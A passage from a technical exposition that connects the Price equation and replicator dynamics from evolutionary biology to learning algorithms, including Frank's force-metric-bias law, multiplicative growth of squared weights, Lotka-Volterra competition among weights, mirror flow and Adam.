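$$\Delta \bar z = \sum_i (x_i' - x_i)\, z_i \;+\; \sum_i x_i'\,(z_i' - z_i).$$

The first sum, the selection term, is the change the new shares would have produced if every trait had stayed the same. The second, the transmission term, adds up the trait changes, weighted by the new shares.

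Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, describes a shopper choosing among three apples with qualities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.5. The shopper takes only the best apple, so its share rises from one third to one, and the selection term is 0.4. If handling first lowers each apple's quality by 0.05, the transmission term is −0.05 and the average rises by 0.35. Here each apple counts as its own descendant. In a breeding population, $x_i'$ is the combined share of $i$'s offspring and $z_i'$ is their average trait, even if mutation has made them look like another type.

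Biologists usually write the equation in terms of relative fitness, $w_i = x_i'/x_i$, which is the growth factor of earlier sections divided by its mean. Its average is therefore one, and the equation becomes

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z).$$

The covariance is positive when members with high trait values tend to have high fitness, and $\mathrm{E}$ is the average over the original shares. The derivation does not depend on why some members gained share. If a falling rock happens to crush the shorter of two trees, the selection term for height is positive. *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, a workshop report, notes that chance can inflate the covariance in this way.

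*Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) shows that the Price equation is the product rule of calculus applied to finite changes. Economists use the same rule to split the wage gap between two groups into a part due to different levels of education and a part due to different pay for the same education. In the Price equation above, the selection term uses the old traits and the transmission term uses the new shares. Using the new traits for selection and the old shares for transmission gives the same total, but often a different amount of selection.

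### From the Price equation to a law of learning

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from this identity and arrives at a formula meant to cover natural selection, Bayesian updating and most learning algorithms:

$$\Delta\theta = \mathbf{M}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}.$$

The force $\mathbf f$ is usually the gradient of performance, where a network's performance is the negative of its loss. The metric $\mathbf M$ is a matrix that rescales the force and can change its direction. The bias $\mathbf b$ covers other systematic changes, such as momentum, and $\boldsymbol\xi$ is random noise with mean zero.

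The derivation begins with a population in which each member has its own value of a single parameter $\theta$. With $\theta$ as the trait, the Price equation reads

$$\Delta\bar\theta = \mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta\theta).$$

If performance alone determines the shares, a member's relative fitness is its performance divided by the share-weighted population average. (The paper's printed formula omits the shares from that average.) If other forces also act, a member's fitness is the observed growth of its share.

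The best-fitting straight line through a plot of fitness against $\theta$ has slope $f = \mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta)/\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$, so the selection term equals $\mathrm{Var}(\theta)\,f$. With several parameters, the variance becomes a matrix $\mathbf M$ of variances and covariances, and the slope becomes a list $\mathbf f$ of slopes, one per parameter, each calculated with the other parameters held fixed. The selection term is then $\mathbf{M}\mathbf{f}$, a result biologists call the Lande equation.

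Suppose selection favours large bodies with a slope of 0.5 and short tails with a slope of −0.2. Both traits have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so large animals tend to have long tails. Average body size then changes by 1 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34 and average tail length by 0.8 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, so tails get longer even though selection favours short ones.

Frank similarly splits the transmission term into the average change in the members' own parameters, $\boldsymbol\gamma$, and the covariance between those changes and fitness. A second regression expresses this covariance as a matrix $\mathbf C$ times a list of slopes $\boldsymbol\beta$, so the transmission term is $\mathbf b = \mathbf C\boldsymbol\beta + \boldsymbol\gamma$.

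Frank then adds the noise term $\boldsymbol\xi$. If we calculate $\mathbf{M}\mathbf{f}$ and $\mathbf b$ from what actually happened, they account for the whole change, so $\boldsymbol\xi$ is zero. It can be nonzero only when the other terms stand for expected values or estimates.

The last step shrinks the population to a single vector of weights. As the members converge, the regression slopes approach an ordinary gradient. But the variances in $\mathbf M$ approach zero, so the selection term disappears, just as selection had no effect on identical organisms in Grimmer's model. Frank therefore replaces the covariance matrix with a metric from another source. He argues that the population affects the change in the mean only through $\mathbf M$, $\mathbf f$ and $\mathbf b$, so an algorithm can set these quantities directly, without a population.

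That is a legitimate way to write an algorithm, but the Price equation no longer determines the terms. In a population, the variation among members fixes $\mathbf M$. For a single network, someone has to choose $\mathbf M$, with few constraints. If the slopes of performance are (1, 0) and an algorithm moves the weights by (1, 2), the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 5) turns the slopes into the step. A suitable metric exists for every step that points even slightly uphill. Any other step, even one chosen at random, fits once we put the remainder into $\mathbf b$. Frank therefore describes the law as "not an empirical hypothesis".

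### How familiar algorithms fit

| Method | Metric | Force | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Covariances of the traits | Slopes of fitness on the traits | Changes during transmission, such as biased mutation | Genetic drift |
| Newton's method | Inverse curvature of the loss | Negative gradient | None | None |
| Stochastic gradient descent | Learning rate | Negative gradient | None | Sampling error from the batch |
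| Adam | Learning rate divided by the recent size of each slope | Negative gradient | Momentum | Sampling error from the batch |

Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature, which is the rate at which the slope changes. In the earlier example with loss $(\theta-3)^2$, one step of gradient descent took the weight from 1 to 1.4. The curvature there is 2, so Newton's method goes from 1 to the minimum at 3 in one step. Mirror descent, which includes multiplicative weights, takes the form $\mathbf{M}\mathbf{f}$ only approximately, with an error that shrinks as the steps get smaller. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, is a bias term.

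Adam keeps two running averages for each weight. One, $m_t$, tracks the slope $g_t$ of performance, and the other, $v_t$, tracks the squared slope. Apart from a correction early in training, its step is

$$\frac{\eta\, m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+c}, \qquad m_t = (1-u)\,g_t + u\,m_{t-1},$$

where $c$ is a tiny constant and $u$ is commonly 0.9. The part that contains $g_t$ is metric times force, and the part that contains $m_{t-1}$ is bias. Frank's own version of the split matches Adam only up to a constant, which makes the step ten times too long when $u$ is 0.9.

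Frank's vocabulary fits Adam less well than the algebra does. He describes the force as driving improvement in proportion to the slope, but Adam divides by the recent size of the slope, which cancels its magnitude. If one weight has a steady slope of 100 and another a steady slope of 0.01, Adam moves both by about $\eta$ per step. Frank also acknowledges that Adam's metric reflects the size and noisiness of the slopes instead of the curvature.

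The common notation is more useful for showing where each method gets its information. Newton's method uses only information from the current point, while Adam also uses past gradients. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search algorithm, tests candidate solutions spread around its current best guess. A biological population can respond to selection only in directions in which its members vary, and strong selection depletes that variation. CMA-ES avoids this problem by keeping its candidates spread widely enough to continue searching, and gradient descent doesn't need variation among members.

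### Groups within populations

The Price equation can also be applied to itself. If a population consists of groups, with mean fitness $\bar w_g$ and mean parameter $\bar\theta_g$ in group $g$, then

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar\theta = \mathrm{Cov}(\bar w_g, \bar\theta_g) + \mathrm{E}(\bar w_g\,\Delta\bar\theta_g).$$

Fitness here is the plain growth factor, so its mean $\bar w$ appears on the left. The quantity $\bar w_g\,\Delta\bar\theta_g$ has the same form as the left side, so we can expand it in the same way, with the members of the group in place of the groups. The total change is then the sum of selection between groups, average selection within groups, and changes in the members. We can repeat the expansion for subgroups at any depth. Mann describes two extremes: selection is entirely between groups if each group contains only one type, and entirely within groups if each group has the same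 mix of types as the whole population.

Frank applies this scheme to algorithms with one loop inside another. The lookahead optimiser, for example, runs several quick steps of ordinary training, moves a stored copy of the weights part of the way towards the result, and starts again from there. Frank compares the quick steps to change within a group, and the slower update to selection and transmission between groups. But there is only one stored copy, so the covariance between groups is zero if calculated literally, and the terms must again come from something other than a population.

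Frank separately treats learning that offspring don't inherit, using a simplified version of an experiment by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. Only one string of 20 binary digits counts as a success, so a random string has about a one in a million chance of succeeding. All failures are equally bad, so selection can't favor one failing string over another until individuals can try out random changes during their lives. Those born closer to the target then find it more often and leave more offspring, which inherit the string their parent was born with and none of the changes.

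The split into levels is valid for any grouping, even an arbitrary one. Suppose a dish contains 100 fast cells, which double, and 100 slow cells, which survive without dividing. A line across the dish initially separates 80 fast and 20 slow cells on the left from 20 fast and 80 slow cells on the right. The fast cells' share of the dish rises from 0.5 to 0.667. The equation attributes 0.06 of this rise to selection between the two sides and 0.107 to selection within them, even though the line has no effect on whether any cell survives or divides.

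Doebeli, Ispolatov and Simon (2017), in *Towards a mechanistic foundation of evolutionary theory*, use a stricter standard, under which selection acts at a level only if the entities at that level multiply and die, as groups do when they split or go extinct. The two sides of the dish do neither, so by this standard there is no selection between them. Likewise, dividing a network into subnetworks and finding a positive term between them would not be evidence that the subnetworks compete.

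### Does an identity explain anything?

Frank concedes that the law is at first "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts", but values it for the connections it reveals and the algorithms it might help design. For example, methods for estimating curvature might help biologists study evolution, and Kalman filters, which track a changing system from noisy measurements, might help improve the algorithms that train networks. Frank leaves both ideas to future work. The law can describe successful algorithms such as Newton's method, momentum and Adam, but all three existed before it, so they are not evidence that it helps anyone find such algorithms.

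Doebeli and colleagues call the Price equation "not really a model, but a useful data visualization tool", because it describes a generation that has already happened. They would start with individuals' birth and death rates and derive fitness from those where possible. Suppose individuals of one type have a birth rate of 1.1 per day and a death rate of 1.0, while individuals of another have a birth rate of 0.1 and never die. Both types grow at 0.1 per day on average, so they have the same fitness in the replicator equation. But a lineage that starts from one individual of the first type has a 91% chance of dying out, while a lineage of the second type has no chance of dying out.

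They also describe simulations in which every individual has the same birth rate and competition sets the death rates. With two traits, the population can cycle indefinitely, and with three it can move chaotically. We could apply the Price equation to every time step of such a simulation without learning where the population will go next.

In *The problem with the price equation* (2020), the economist Matthijs van Veelen accepts that the terms have a clear meaning in some simple linear models, but makes a different complaint, that they become "meaningless" when fitness can depend on traits in any way. Suppose plants of height 2 leave two seedlings each, while plants of heights 1 and 3 leave one. In a population split equally between heights 1 and 2, the slope of relative fitness on height is 0.67. In one split equally between heights 2 and 3, it is −0.67, and in one with equal numbers of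 all three, it is zero. A plant of a given height leaves the same number of seedlings in all three populations, so the slope depends partly on the mix of heights present.

*The Generalized Price Equation* develops this point by deriving a separate Price-like identity for each model that might have generated the data. All of these identities hold for any data, but each has a meaningful interpretation only if its model is correct. Van Veelen concludes that biologists should choose between them by testing the models against the data, as statisticians do. The dispute matters most for Hamilton's rule, which predicts when helping relatives will spread even though it reduces the helper's own reproduction. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* reports opinions ranging from the claim that the rule almost never holds to the claim that it is as general as the theory of natural selection. It traces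 the claim of generality to derivations that use the Price equation.

According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price himself told the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1973 that the equation was less useful than expected, because it didn't separate selection pressure from properties of the population. Frank's regression step splits the covariance into a slope and a variance, but the slope can also depend on the population, as in the plant example, so the split doesn't always separate the two.

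Defenders of the equation generally don't claim that it makes predictions by itself. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* applies it to songs that people pass on to one another. The paper grants that the two sides of the equation contain the same information and that the terms may differ in the next cultural generation, but says the charge of triviality "misses the point". Luque and Baravalle (2021), in *The mirror of physics*, argue that the equation can unify evolutionary biology. *Price's equation made clear* says it provides the formal basis for several topics, especially the evolution of social behaviour.

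Okasha and Otsuka take a middle position in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*. They argue that the terms can represent causes, but only if we add substantive assumptions about what causes what. In the 2026 paper, Frank similarly says that the split has no causal meaning until someone specifies what to hold fixed while something else changes.

The defence is convincing for much of biology, where researchers can usually identify individuals and their offspring before they calculate anything. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* makes clear that even this general equation presupposes a mapping from parents to offspring. It also mentions that researchers have proposed Price-like splits for changes in the brain and for learning from rewards. Inside an artificial network, we have to choose the mapping and the shares ourselves, and the result depends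 on what we choose.

### One training step, several amounts of selection

Consider two neurons that feed directly into a network's output. Each neuron's output weight determines how strongly its activity counts there. The trait is how strongly each neuron responds, on average, to pictures of cats. One training step changes them as follows:

| | Output weight before | Output weight after | Trait before | Trait after |
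|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

It seems natural to treat each neuron as its own descendant, as with the apples. Suppose a neuron's share is its fraction of the total output weight. The shares change from 1/2 and 1/2 to 1/3 and 2/3, so the selection term is −1/6 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 0.6, or about 0.067. The transmission term is 1/3 × 0.1, or about 0.033. The two terms add up to 0.1, the rise in the average trait from 0.4 to 0.5.

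We could equally well base the shares on squared output weights, which would also work if some weights were negative. The new shares would then be 1/5 and 4/5. If we counted neurons instead, both shares would stay at 1/2.

| Basis for shares | Selection | Transmission | Change in the average trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output weight | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Squared output weight | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.4 to 0.54 |
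| Number of neurons | 0 | 0.05 | 0.4 to 0.45 |

All three rows describe the same step in the same network, but selection accounts for two thirds of the change in the first row, six sevenths in the second and none in the third. The averages also differ, so the rows aren't competing explanations of the same fact. Even with the shares based on output weight, using the new traits in the selection term and the old shares in the transmission term would reduce the selection term from 0.067 to 0.05 and raise the transmission term to 0.05.

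The network's response doesn't depend on how we define the shares. If these two neurons supply the whole output, the average output for the cat pictures rises from 1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.8 to 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.5. That gives some reason to weight neurons by their output weights when asking how they contribute to the output, but it doesn't show that the neurons are reproducing or that selection caused the step.

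### Any positive quantities obey the replicator equation

A similar identity produces the replicator equation itself. Take any quantities $y_1, \dots, y_n$ that stay positive and change smoothly over time. Let $Y$ be their total and $x_i = y_i/Y$ their shares, and define the fitness of each as its logarithmic growth rate:

$$f_i = \frac{d \ln y_i}{dt} = \frac{1}{y_i}\frac{dy_i}{dt}.$$

Since $\ln x_i = \ln y_i - \ln Y$, the logarithm of the share grows at the rate $f_i - \frac{1}{Y}\frac{dY}{dt}$. The total grows at the rate $\frac{dY}{dt} = \sum_k y_k f_k$, and dividing this by $Y$ gives $\sum_k x_k f_k$, which is the mean fitness $\bar f$. Therefore

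$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f).$$

The proof doesn't depend on what the quantities are or why they change. Three growing children's shares of their combined height obey the equation, and so do the shares of any set of network weights while the weights stay positive. If some weights are negative, we can use their squares until one of them reaches zero. Squaring doubles every growth rate, so fitness also depends on whether we square the weights.

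This definition also brings in other results from evolutionary theory. With these fitnesses held at their current values, the replicator equation follows the natural gradient of mean fitness. Any smooth change in positive shares is therefore steepest ascent at each moment, on a mean fitness defined from that same change. This is true even of rock-paper-scissors, where the population cycles because the fitnesses change as it moves.

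A version of Fisher's theorem also holds for finite steps, whatever caused them. If the trait in the Price equation is relative fitness, the selection term is the variance in relative fitness, which is again the squared Fisher-Rao length of the step. This variance is 1/9 for the two neurons when their shares are based on output weight. Frank suggests that the Fisher metric may appear in so many fields because it follows from simple definitions. If so, finding the metric in a new system is no better evidence of biology than finding the replicator equation there.

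As with bacteria, the replicator equation can be wrong about a network only if fitness comes from something other than the change it is supposed to explain. One proposal for the two neurons is that the network took a step of plain gradient descent on a single picture, and that the trait is each neuron's activity on that picture. The output weights would then change in proportion to activity, so the first weight would rise a third as much as the second. In the example the first didn't rise at all, so the proposal is false, though the Price equation would have fitted either outcome.

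For weights that stay positive, gradient flow gives a fitness in advance, equal to minus the slope of the loss divided by the weight. But the replicator equation multiplies this fitness by the weight, which cancels the division, so writing gradient flow this way adds nothing to the original rule. If two weights of 0.01 and 1 have the same downward slope, the smaller has 100 times the fitness, yet both grow by the same amount. Multiplicative growth is a substantive claim about training only where a weight's growth rate relative to its size depends on the slope without this division.

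## Weights: when gradient descent becomes multiplicative growth

Gradient descent multiplies each weight by a factor, as selection multiplies each type's share, if the model's weights are the squares $w_i = u_i^2$ of the numbers $u_i$ that training adjusts. The function that maps $u_i$ to $w_i$ is called the parametrization. From here on, $w_i$ stands for a weight, not a type's growth factor.

The slope of the loss with respect to $u_i$ is $2u_i\,\partial L/\partial w_i$, so under gradient flow $du_i/dt = -2u_i\,\partial L/\partial w_i$. The weight changes $2u_i$ times as fast as $u_i$, which gives

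$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = -4\,w_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}.$$

The logarithm of each weight therefore grows at the rate $-4\,\partial L/\partial w_i$, which is the weight's fitness. The loss determines this fitness in advance, whereas for ordinary weights fitness had to be calculated by dividing by the weight, which made the same equation trivial. Weights with the same downward slope now grow by the same percentage instead of the same amount, and a weight of zero stays at zero.

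Amid and Warmuth (2020), in *Reparameterizing Mirror Descent as Gradient Descent*, identify this as multiplicative weights in continuous time, without the step that rescales the weights to sum to one. They use $w = u^2/4$, which removes the factor of 4, and credit the special case to Ethan Akin's 1979 book on population genetics. Each weight's share of the total follows the replicator equation exactly. They confine $u$ to a sphere to keep the total at one.

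When $w_i = u_i^2$, a small change $dw_i$ requires a change of $dw_i/(2u_i)$ in $u_i$, so the squared distance moved in $u$ is $\sum_i dw_i^2/(4w_i)$. This is a quarter of the squared Fisher-Rao length, so steepest descent in $u$ is natural gradient descent in $w$.

The growth law depends on the parametrization. Training the logarithm of a weight, so that $w = e^u$, gives $dw/dt = -w^2\,\partial L/\partial w$, whereas multiplicative growth has only one factor of $w$. The second factor slows changes in small weights, much as the softmax gradient slows changes in the probabilities of rare options.

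### Networks with one path per input

Theorists study this law in diagonal linear networks, which multiply each input by one trained number $u_i$, then by another, $v_i$, and add up the results. The weight on input $i$ is $w_i = u_i v_i$. If the two numbers start equal, they stay equal, and the weight follows the squared law with 2 in place of 4. If they start unequal, gradient flow preserves $\lambda = u^2 - v^2$, and

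$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\sqrt{4w^2 + \lambda^2}\;\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

Growth is nearly multiplicative when the weight is much larger than $\lambda$ and nearly additive when it is much smaller. The same network can therefore follow either law, depending on its starting values.

Weights in this version can also change sign. *Optimization Insights into Deep Diagonal Linear Networks* (2024) writes each weight as the difference between two quantities, $(u+v)^2/4$ and $(u-v)^2/4$. One grows at the same percentage rate as the other shrinks. A signed weight behaves like the difference in size between two populations with opposite fitnesses, and it passes through zero when the smaller population overtakes the larger.

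### Weights as competing species

Suppose the model is linear and the loss is half the average squared error. Let $b_i$ be the average product of input $i$ and the target, and $C_{ij}$ the average product of inputs $i$ and $j$, or their overlap. The squared parametrization then gives

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = 4\,w_i\Big(b_i - \sum_j C_{ij}\,w_j\Big).$$

Berthier (2022), in *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks*, points out that this is the Lotka-Volterra equation from ecology. Each weight corresponds to the population size of a species. Apart from the factor of 4, $b_i$ is the growth rate of species $i$ when all species are rare, and $C_{ij}$ is the amount by which each unit of species $j$ reduces that rate. Weights with overlapping inputs compete because they reduce the same error, so what one weight removes is no longer there to drive the other's growth.

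Take two inputs with $b = (1, 0.8)$, each with an average square of 1. Alone, the weights would settle at 1 and 0.8. If the overlap is 0.5, both growth rates reach zero at weights of 0.8 and 0.4, so both weights persist at smaller values.

If the overlap is 0.9, the first weight eventually drives the second toward zero. When both start at 0.01, the second rises to about 0.20, then declines as the first approaches 1. Its growth rate is by then close to 4 × (0.8 − 0.9 × 1) = −0.4, so it loses about a third of its size per unit of time. The second weight can settle at a positive value only if the overlap is below 0.8.

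The second weight dies out because squares cannot be negative, not because its input is useless. Without that restriction, the loss is lowest at weights of about 1.47 and −0.53, and ordinary gradient flow on the weights would go there. So would the signed version, provided that $u$ and $v$ start slightly unequal.

The shares of the two weights follow the replicator equation, but their fitness also depends on the total size of the weights, which the shares don't determine. Josef Hofbauer showed in 1981 how to fix this by adding a type with a constant size of 1 and a fitness of zero. This type doesn't correspond to any weight. At the coexistence point, the added type and the two weights have sizes of 1, 0.8 and 0.4, so their shares are 0.455, 0.364 and 0.182. Once time is rescaled, each fitness is a linear function of the shares, as in a game between randomly matched individuals. A Lotka-Volterra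 system with $n$ species is therefore equivalent to a replicator equation with $n+1$ types.

### Why these weights can't cycle

In ecology, one species may harm another more than the other harms it. Three competing species can then cycle indefinitely, and four can fluctuate chaotically. The weights can't do either, because $C_{ij} = C_{ji}$. All the weights share one loss, and $C_{ij}$ is its second derivative with respect to $w_i$ and $w_j$, which doesn't depend on the order of differentiation.

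The flow therefore has a potential, $-4L$, as games with symmetric payoffs do, and this rules out cycles. The same is true of every gradient flow on a single fixed loss, whatever the parametrization, so the absence of cycles is not specific to multiplicative growth.

The overlaps also rule out a familiar outcome in ecology, where the species established first keeps the other out. This can happen when each species harms the other more than it harms itself. For two weights it would require $C_{12}^2 > C_{11}C_{22}$, which is impossible for average products. If all weights start above zero, they end at the lowest loss that non-negative weights can reach.

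### Learning in stages

When the inputs don't overlap, each weight grows independently along an S-shaped logistic curve. If each input has an average square of 1,

$$w_i(t) = \frac{b_i}{1 + \left(\frac{b_i}{w_i(0)} - 1\right)e^{-4b_i t}} .$$

*Position* (2025) derives the same curve for the two-layer version, with 2 in place of 4. Two weights that start at 0.001 and end at 1 and 0.5 reach half their final values after 1.73 and 3.11 units of time. If training changed the weights directly, both would be halfway after about 0.69 units. Multiplicative growth makes a network learn stronger relationships first, and smaller starting weights make the stages more distinct.

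Berthier proves a version of this for inputs that interact. As the starting weights approach zero, training becomes a series of long pauses separated by sudden changes. During each pause, the weights that have switched on minimise the loss while the rest stay near zero. The theorem assumes that no two inputs have a positive overlap, so the species help one another grow and no weight shrinks during training. Even so, in Berthier's simulation with four weights, the last to switch on had the second-largest final value and reduced the loss the most.

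*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) describes the whole path under much weaker assumptions about the data, and includes cases where the number of active weights falls as well as rises.

A weight can grow and then shrink back towards zero. Suppose the target is the sum of two inputs that don't overlap, and a third input overlaps with each by 0.6. Then $b = (1, 1, 1.2)$. From a tiny start, the third weight grows fastest and approaches 1.2. The other two then still grow at a rate of 4 × (1 − 0.6 × 1.2) = 1.12, so they rise and push the third back towards zero, and the weights end at (1, 1, 0). An ecologist might describe this as two specialists displacing a generalist, which matches the equation even though no reproduction takes place.

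### Depth changes the law

The replicator equation, with fitness proportional to the slope, belongs to networks with exactly two layers. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) treats diagonal networks with $h$ layers whose numbers for each input start equal. Its equation implies that each weight changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -h\,w^{\,2-2/h}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

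To compare the laws, suppose two weights start at 0.01 and 0.02 and always have the same slope:

| Layers | Speed proportional to | Smaller weight when the larger reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 2 | $w$ | 0.25 |
| 3 | $w^{4/3}$ | 0.092 |
| 4 | $w^{3/2}$ | 0.053 |

If two weights are equally useful, training with one layer preserves the difference between them, and training with two layers preserves their ratio. With three or more layers, the larger weight grows by a larger percentage. We could still write these deeper cases as replicator equations, but fitness would then depend on the weight's own size, so equally useful weights of different sizes would have different fitness.

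### Which parametrizations have a fixed geometry

Multiplicative growth is one case of mirror flow, the continuous-time form of mirror descent. A mirror flow has a strictly convex function $R$ that sets the measure of distance:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\nabla R(w) = -\nabla L(w).$$

For squared weights, $R(w) = \tfrac14\sum_i (w_i \ln w_i - w_i)$, and its derivative with respect to each weight is $\tfrac14 \ln w_i$. For weights trained directly, $R(w) = \tfrac12\sum_i w_i^2$, so mirror flow is ordinary gradient flow. Training can therefore be a mirror flow without the weights growing multiplicatively.

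The choice of $R$ helps predict which solution training finds when many fit the data. If the only requirement is $3w_1 + w_2 = 3$, ordinary gradient flow from zero ends at (0.9, 0.3), the solution nearest to zero in Euclidean distance. If each weight is instead the square of a trained parameter and starts at 0.001, training ends at about (0.997, 0.010). As the starting weights approach zero, the result approaches (1, 0), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

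*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a general condition for gradient flow on $u$ to be mirror flow on $w = G(u)$. The condition is based on a property of mirror flow that follows from integrating its equation. The current weights depend on the starting weights and the sum of all past slopes, but not on the order of those slopes. Bayes' rule has the same property, since the posterior after a head and a tail doesn't depend on which came first.

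A parametrization is commuting if it respects this indifference to order. Moving $u$ along the slope of $w_i$ for some time, and then along the slope of $w_j$, must lead to the same place as making the two moves in reverse. With $G_i(u)$ for the function that produces $w_i$, the condition for every pair is

$$\nabla^2 G_j\,\nabla G_i - \nabla^2 G_i\,\nabla G_j = 0 .$$

Li and colleagues prove that a commuting parametrization is sufficient for mirror flow from any starting point if it is also regular, meaning small changes in $u$ can move $w$ in every direction. They also assume a technical condition on how long the moves can continue. The resulting $R$ depends on the parametrization and the starting point but not on the loss.

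Their necessary condition is slightly weaker. Write $[\nabla G_i, \nabla G_j]$ for the left side of the equation above, and $J$ for the matrix of slopes of $w$ with respect to $u$. If every starting point has an $R$ that works for all losses, including losses that change during training, then the parametrization must be regular and

$$J\,[\nabla G_i, \nabla G_j] = 0,$$

with the same requirement for brackets formed from other brackets. Reversing two small moves may then change $u$, but the leading part of that change must leave $w$ alone. Li and colleagues conjecture that this weaker condition is also sufficient.

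The gradient flows of squared weights commute because each $u_i$ affects only its own weight. They do not commute if $w_1 = u_1^2$ and $w_2 = u_1u_2$. Let $u$ start at $(1, 0)$. Following the gradient of $w_1$ for a suitable time doubles $u_1$, and following the gradient of $w_2$ for a suitable time turns $(u_1, u_2)$ into $(1.25u_1 + 0.75u_2,\; 0.75u_1 + 1.25u_2)$. The first move followed by the second gives weights of 6.25 and 3.75, while the reverse order gives 6.25 and 1.875. A mirror flow's endpoint depends only on its starting point and the loss gradient with respect to the weights, summed over time. That sum is the same in both orders, so no mirror flow can produce both results.

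### Why standard layers fail

These two weights are entries of a matrix multiplied by its own transpose, and Li and colleagues show that such products don't commute. Products of two different matrices don't commute either, and two consecutive fully connected layers with no nonlinear function between them form such a product. The effective weight from an input to an output is the sum, over hidden neurons, of the incoming weight times the outgoing weight. All the effective weights from one input share the same incoming weights, so raising one changes how easily training can raise the others.

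The same problem affects attention, where a language model multiplies a "query" matrix by a "key" matrix, and LoRA, which fine-tunes an existing layer by adding a product of two thin matrices to it. A network with nonlinear functions between its layers has no fixed list of effective weights. Its outputs on the training examples could be used instead, but they usually depend on many of the same trained numbers, so we have little reason to expect them to commute.

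A parametrization that fails the test can still have weights that grow multiplicatively for a while, but no single measure of distance between effective weights describes its training for every loss.

Vega, Molinari and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization by Reparametrization*, recover one of the excluded cases by letting the speed of training vary. They study a linear network with a fully connected hidden layer and one output. If $W$ holds the incoming weights and $a$ the outgoing ones, the effective weights are $\beta = Wa$. For a balanced start, meaning $W^\top W = aa^\top$, they follow

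$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = -\left(\|\beta\|\,I + \frac{\beta\beta^\top}{\|\beta\|}\right)\nabla L(\beta),$$

where $\|\beta\|$ is the length of $\beta$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. No function $R$ produces this equation directly. But the network follows the same path as a mirror flow with $R(\beta) = \tfrac23\|\beta\|^{3/2}$, and only its speed along the path differs, by a factor of $\|\beta\|^{1/2}$. Earlier work by Azulay and colleagues had found this relation. Vega and colleagues prove that for convex losses the flow continues for all time and converges to a minimum, as long as the starting loss is lower than the loss at $\beta = 0$. They extend the approach to weight normalization, which trains the length and direction of a weight vector separately.

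This gives mirror flow but not selection among individual weights. The length of $\beta$ grows multiplicatively, but a single effective weight can leave zero. At $\beta = (1, 0)$, for example, a downward slope on the second weight moves it immediately. The law is also unchanged by rotating the axes, so it gives no reason to treat the original weights as the competing types rather than some mixtures of them. The balanced start is restrictive too, because it requires every hidden neuron to begin with a multiple of the same incoming weights, which ordinary random initialisation doesn't produce.

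### Weight decay

If weight decay shrinks every trained parameter at a rate $\alpha$, it lowers the fitness of every squared weight by $2\alpha$. Because this reduction is uniform, it cancels out of the replicator equation for the shares, as a death rate common to all species would. Weight decay can still affect the shares indirectly, because the slopes of the loss change as the weights shrink.

For weights of the form $w = uv$, decay also changes the geometry, because $\lambda = u^2 - v^2$ now shrinks at the rate $2\alpha$. Growth can therefore shift from nearly additive to nearly multiplicative during a single training run. If $\lambda$ starts at 1, doubling a weight from 0.1 to 0.2 raises its speed per unit of slope only from 1.02 to 1.08. Once decay has reduced $\lambda$ to 0.01, the same doubling raises the speed from 0.20 to 0.40.

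Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow*, prove a general version, in which $R$ changes over time by an amount that depends on the accumulated decay. Both the parametrization and the penalty must satisfy commuting and regularity conditions. The change persists after weight decay is switched off, because gradient flow without decay preserves whatever $\lambda$ remains. Jacobs et al. report that switching off weight decay partway through training can improve performance on new data.

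### Finite steps and noise

Amid and Warmuth note that their equivalence holds only in continuous time, although some versions with finite steps come with the same regret bounds as the originals. For squared weights, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and slope $g = \partial L/\partial w$ gives

$$w' = w\,(1 - 2\eta g)^2 .$$

This is still multiplication, so the shares follow the discrete replicator equation exactly. But the growth factor is $(1-2\eta g)^2$ instead of the $e^{-4\eta g}$ of multiplicative weights. For $\eta g = -0.1$ the two factors are close, at 1.44 and 1.49. At $\eta g = 0.5$ the gradient step sets the weight to exactly zero, where it stays. Above $\eta g = 1$ the weight grows, although a positive slope should shrink it.

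Random batches can also shrink a weight even when the average slope is zero. Suppose $\eta g$ alternates between 0.1 and −0.1. The weight is multiplied by 0.64 and then by 1.44, which leaves it about 8% smaller after two steps. In biology, a type's long-run growth in a fluctuating environment likewise depends on the geometric mean of its growth factors. Jacobs and colleagues cite related findings that noise and large learning rates favour solutions with few active weights.

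Momentum breaks the multiplicative form altogether, because the earlier steps it carries forward date from when the weight had a different size.

### Adam

Adam departs further from the theorem. Its division by the recent size of each slope makes it resemble sign descent, which moves every trained number at the same speed and uses only the sign of the slope. For squared weights, sign descent gives

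$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = -2\sqrt{w_i}\;\operatorname{sign}\!\Big(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\Big).$$

Small weights now grow faster in percentage terms than large ones, and a steeper slope gives no advantage. In the example with an overlap of 0.9, both weights rise together to about 0.42 before the second declines, whereas under gradient flow the second never exceeds about 0.20. The first weight still wins because the loss has the same minimum.

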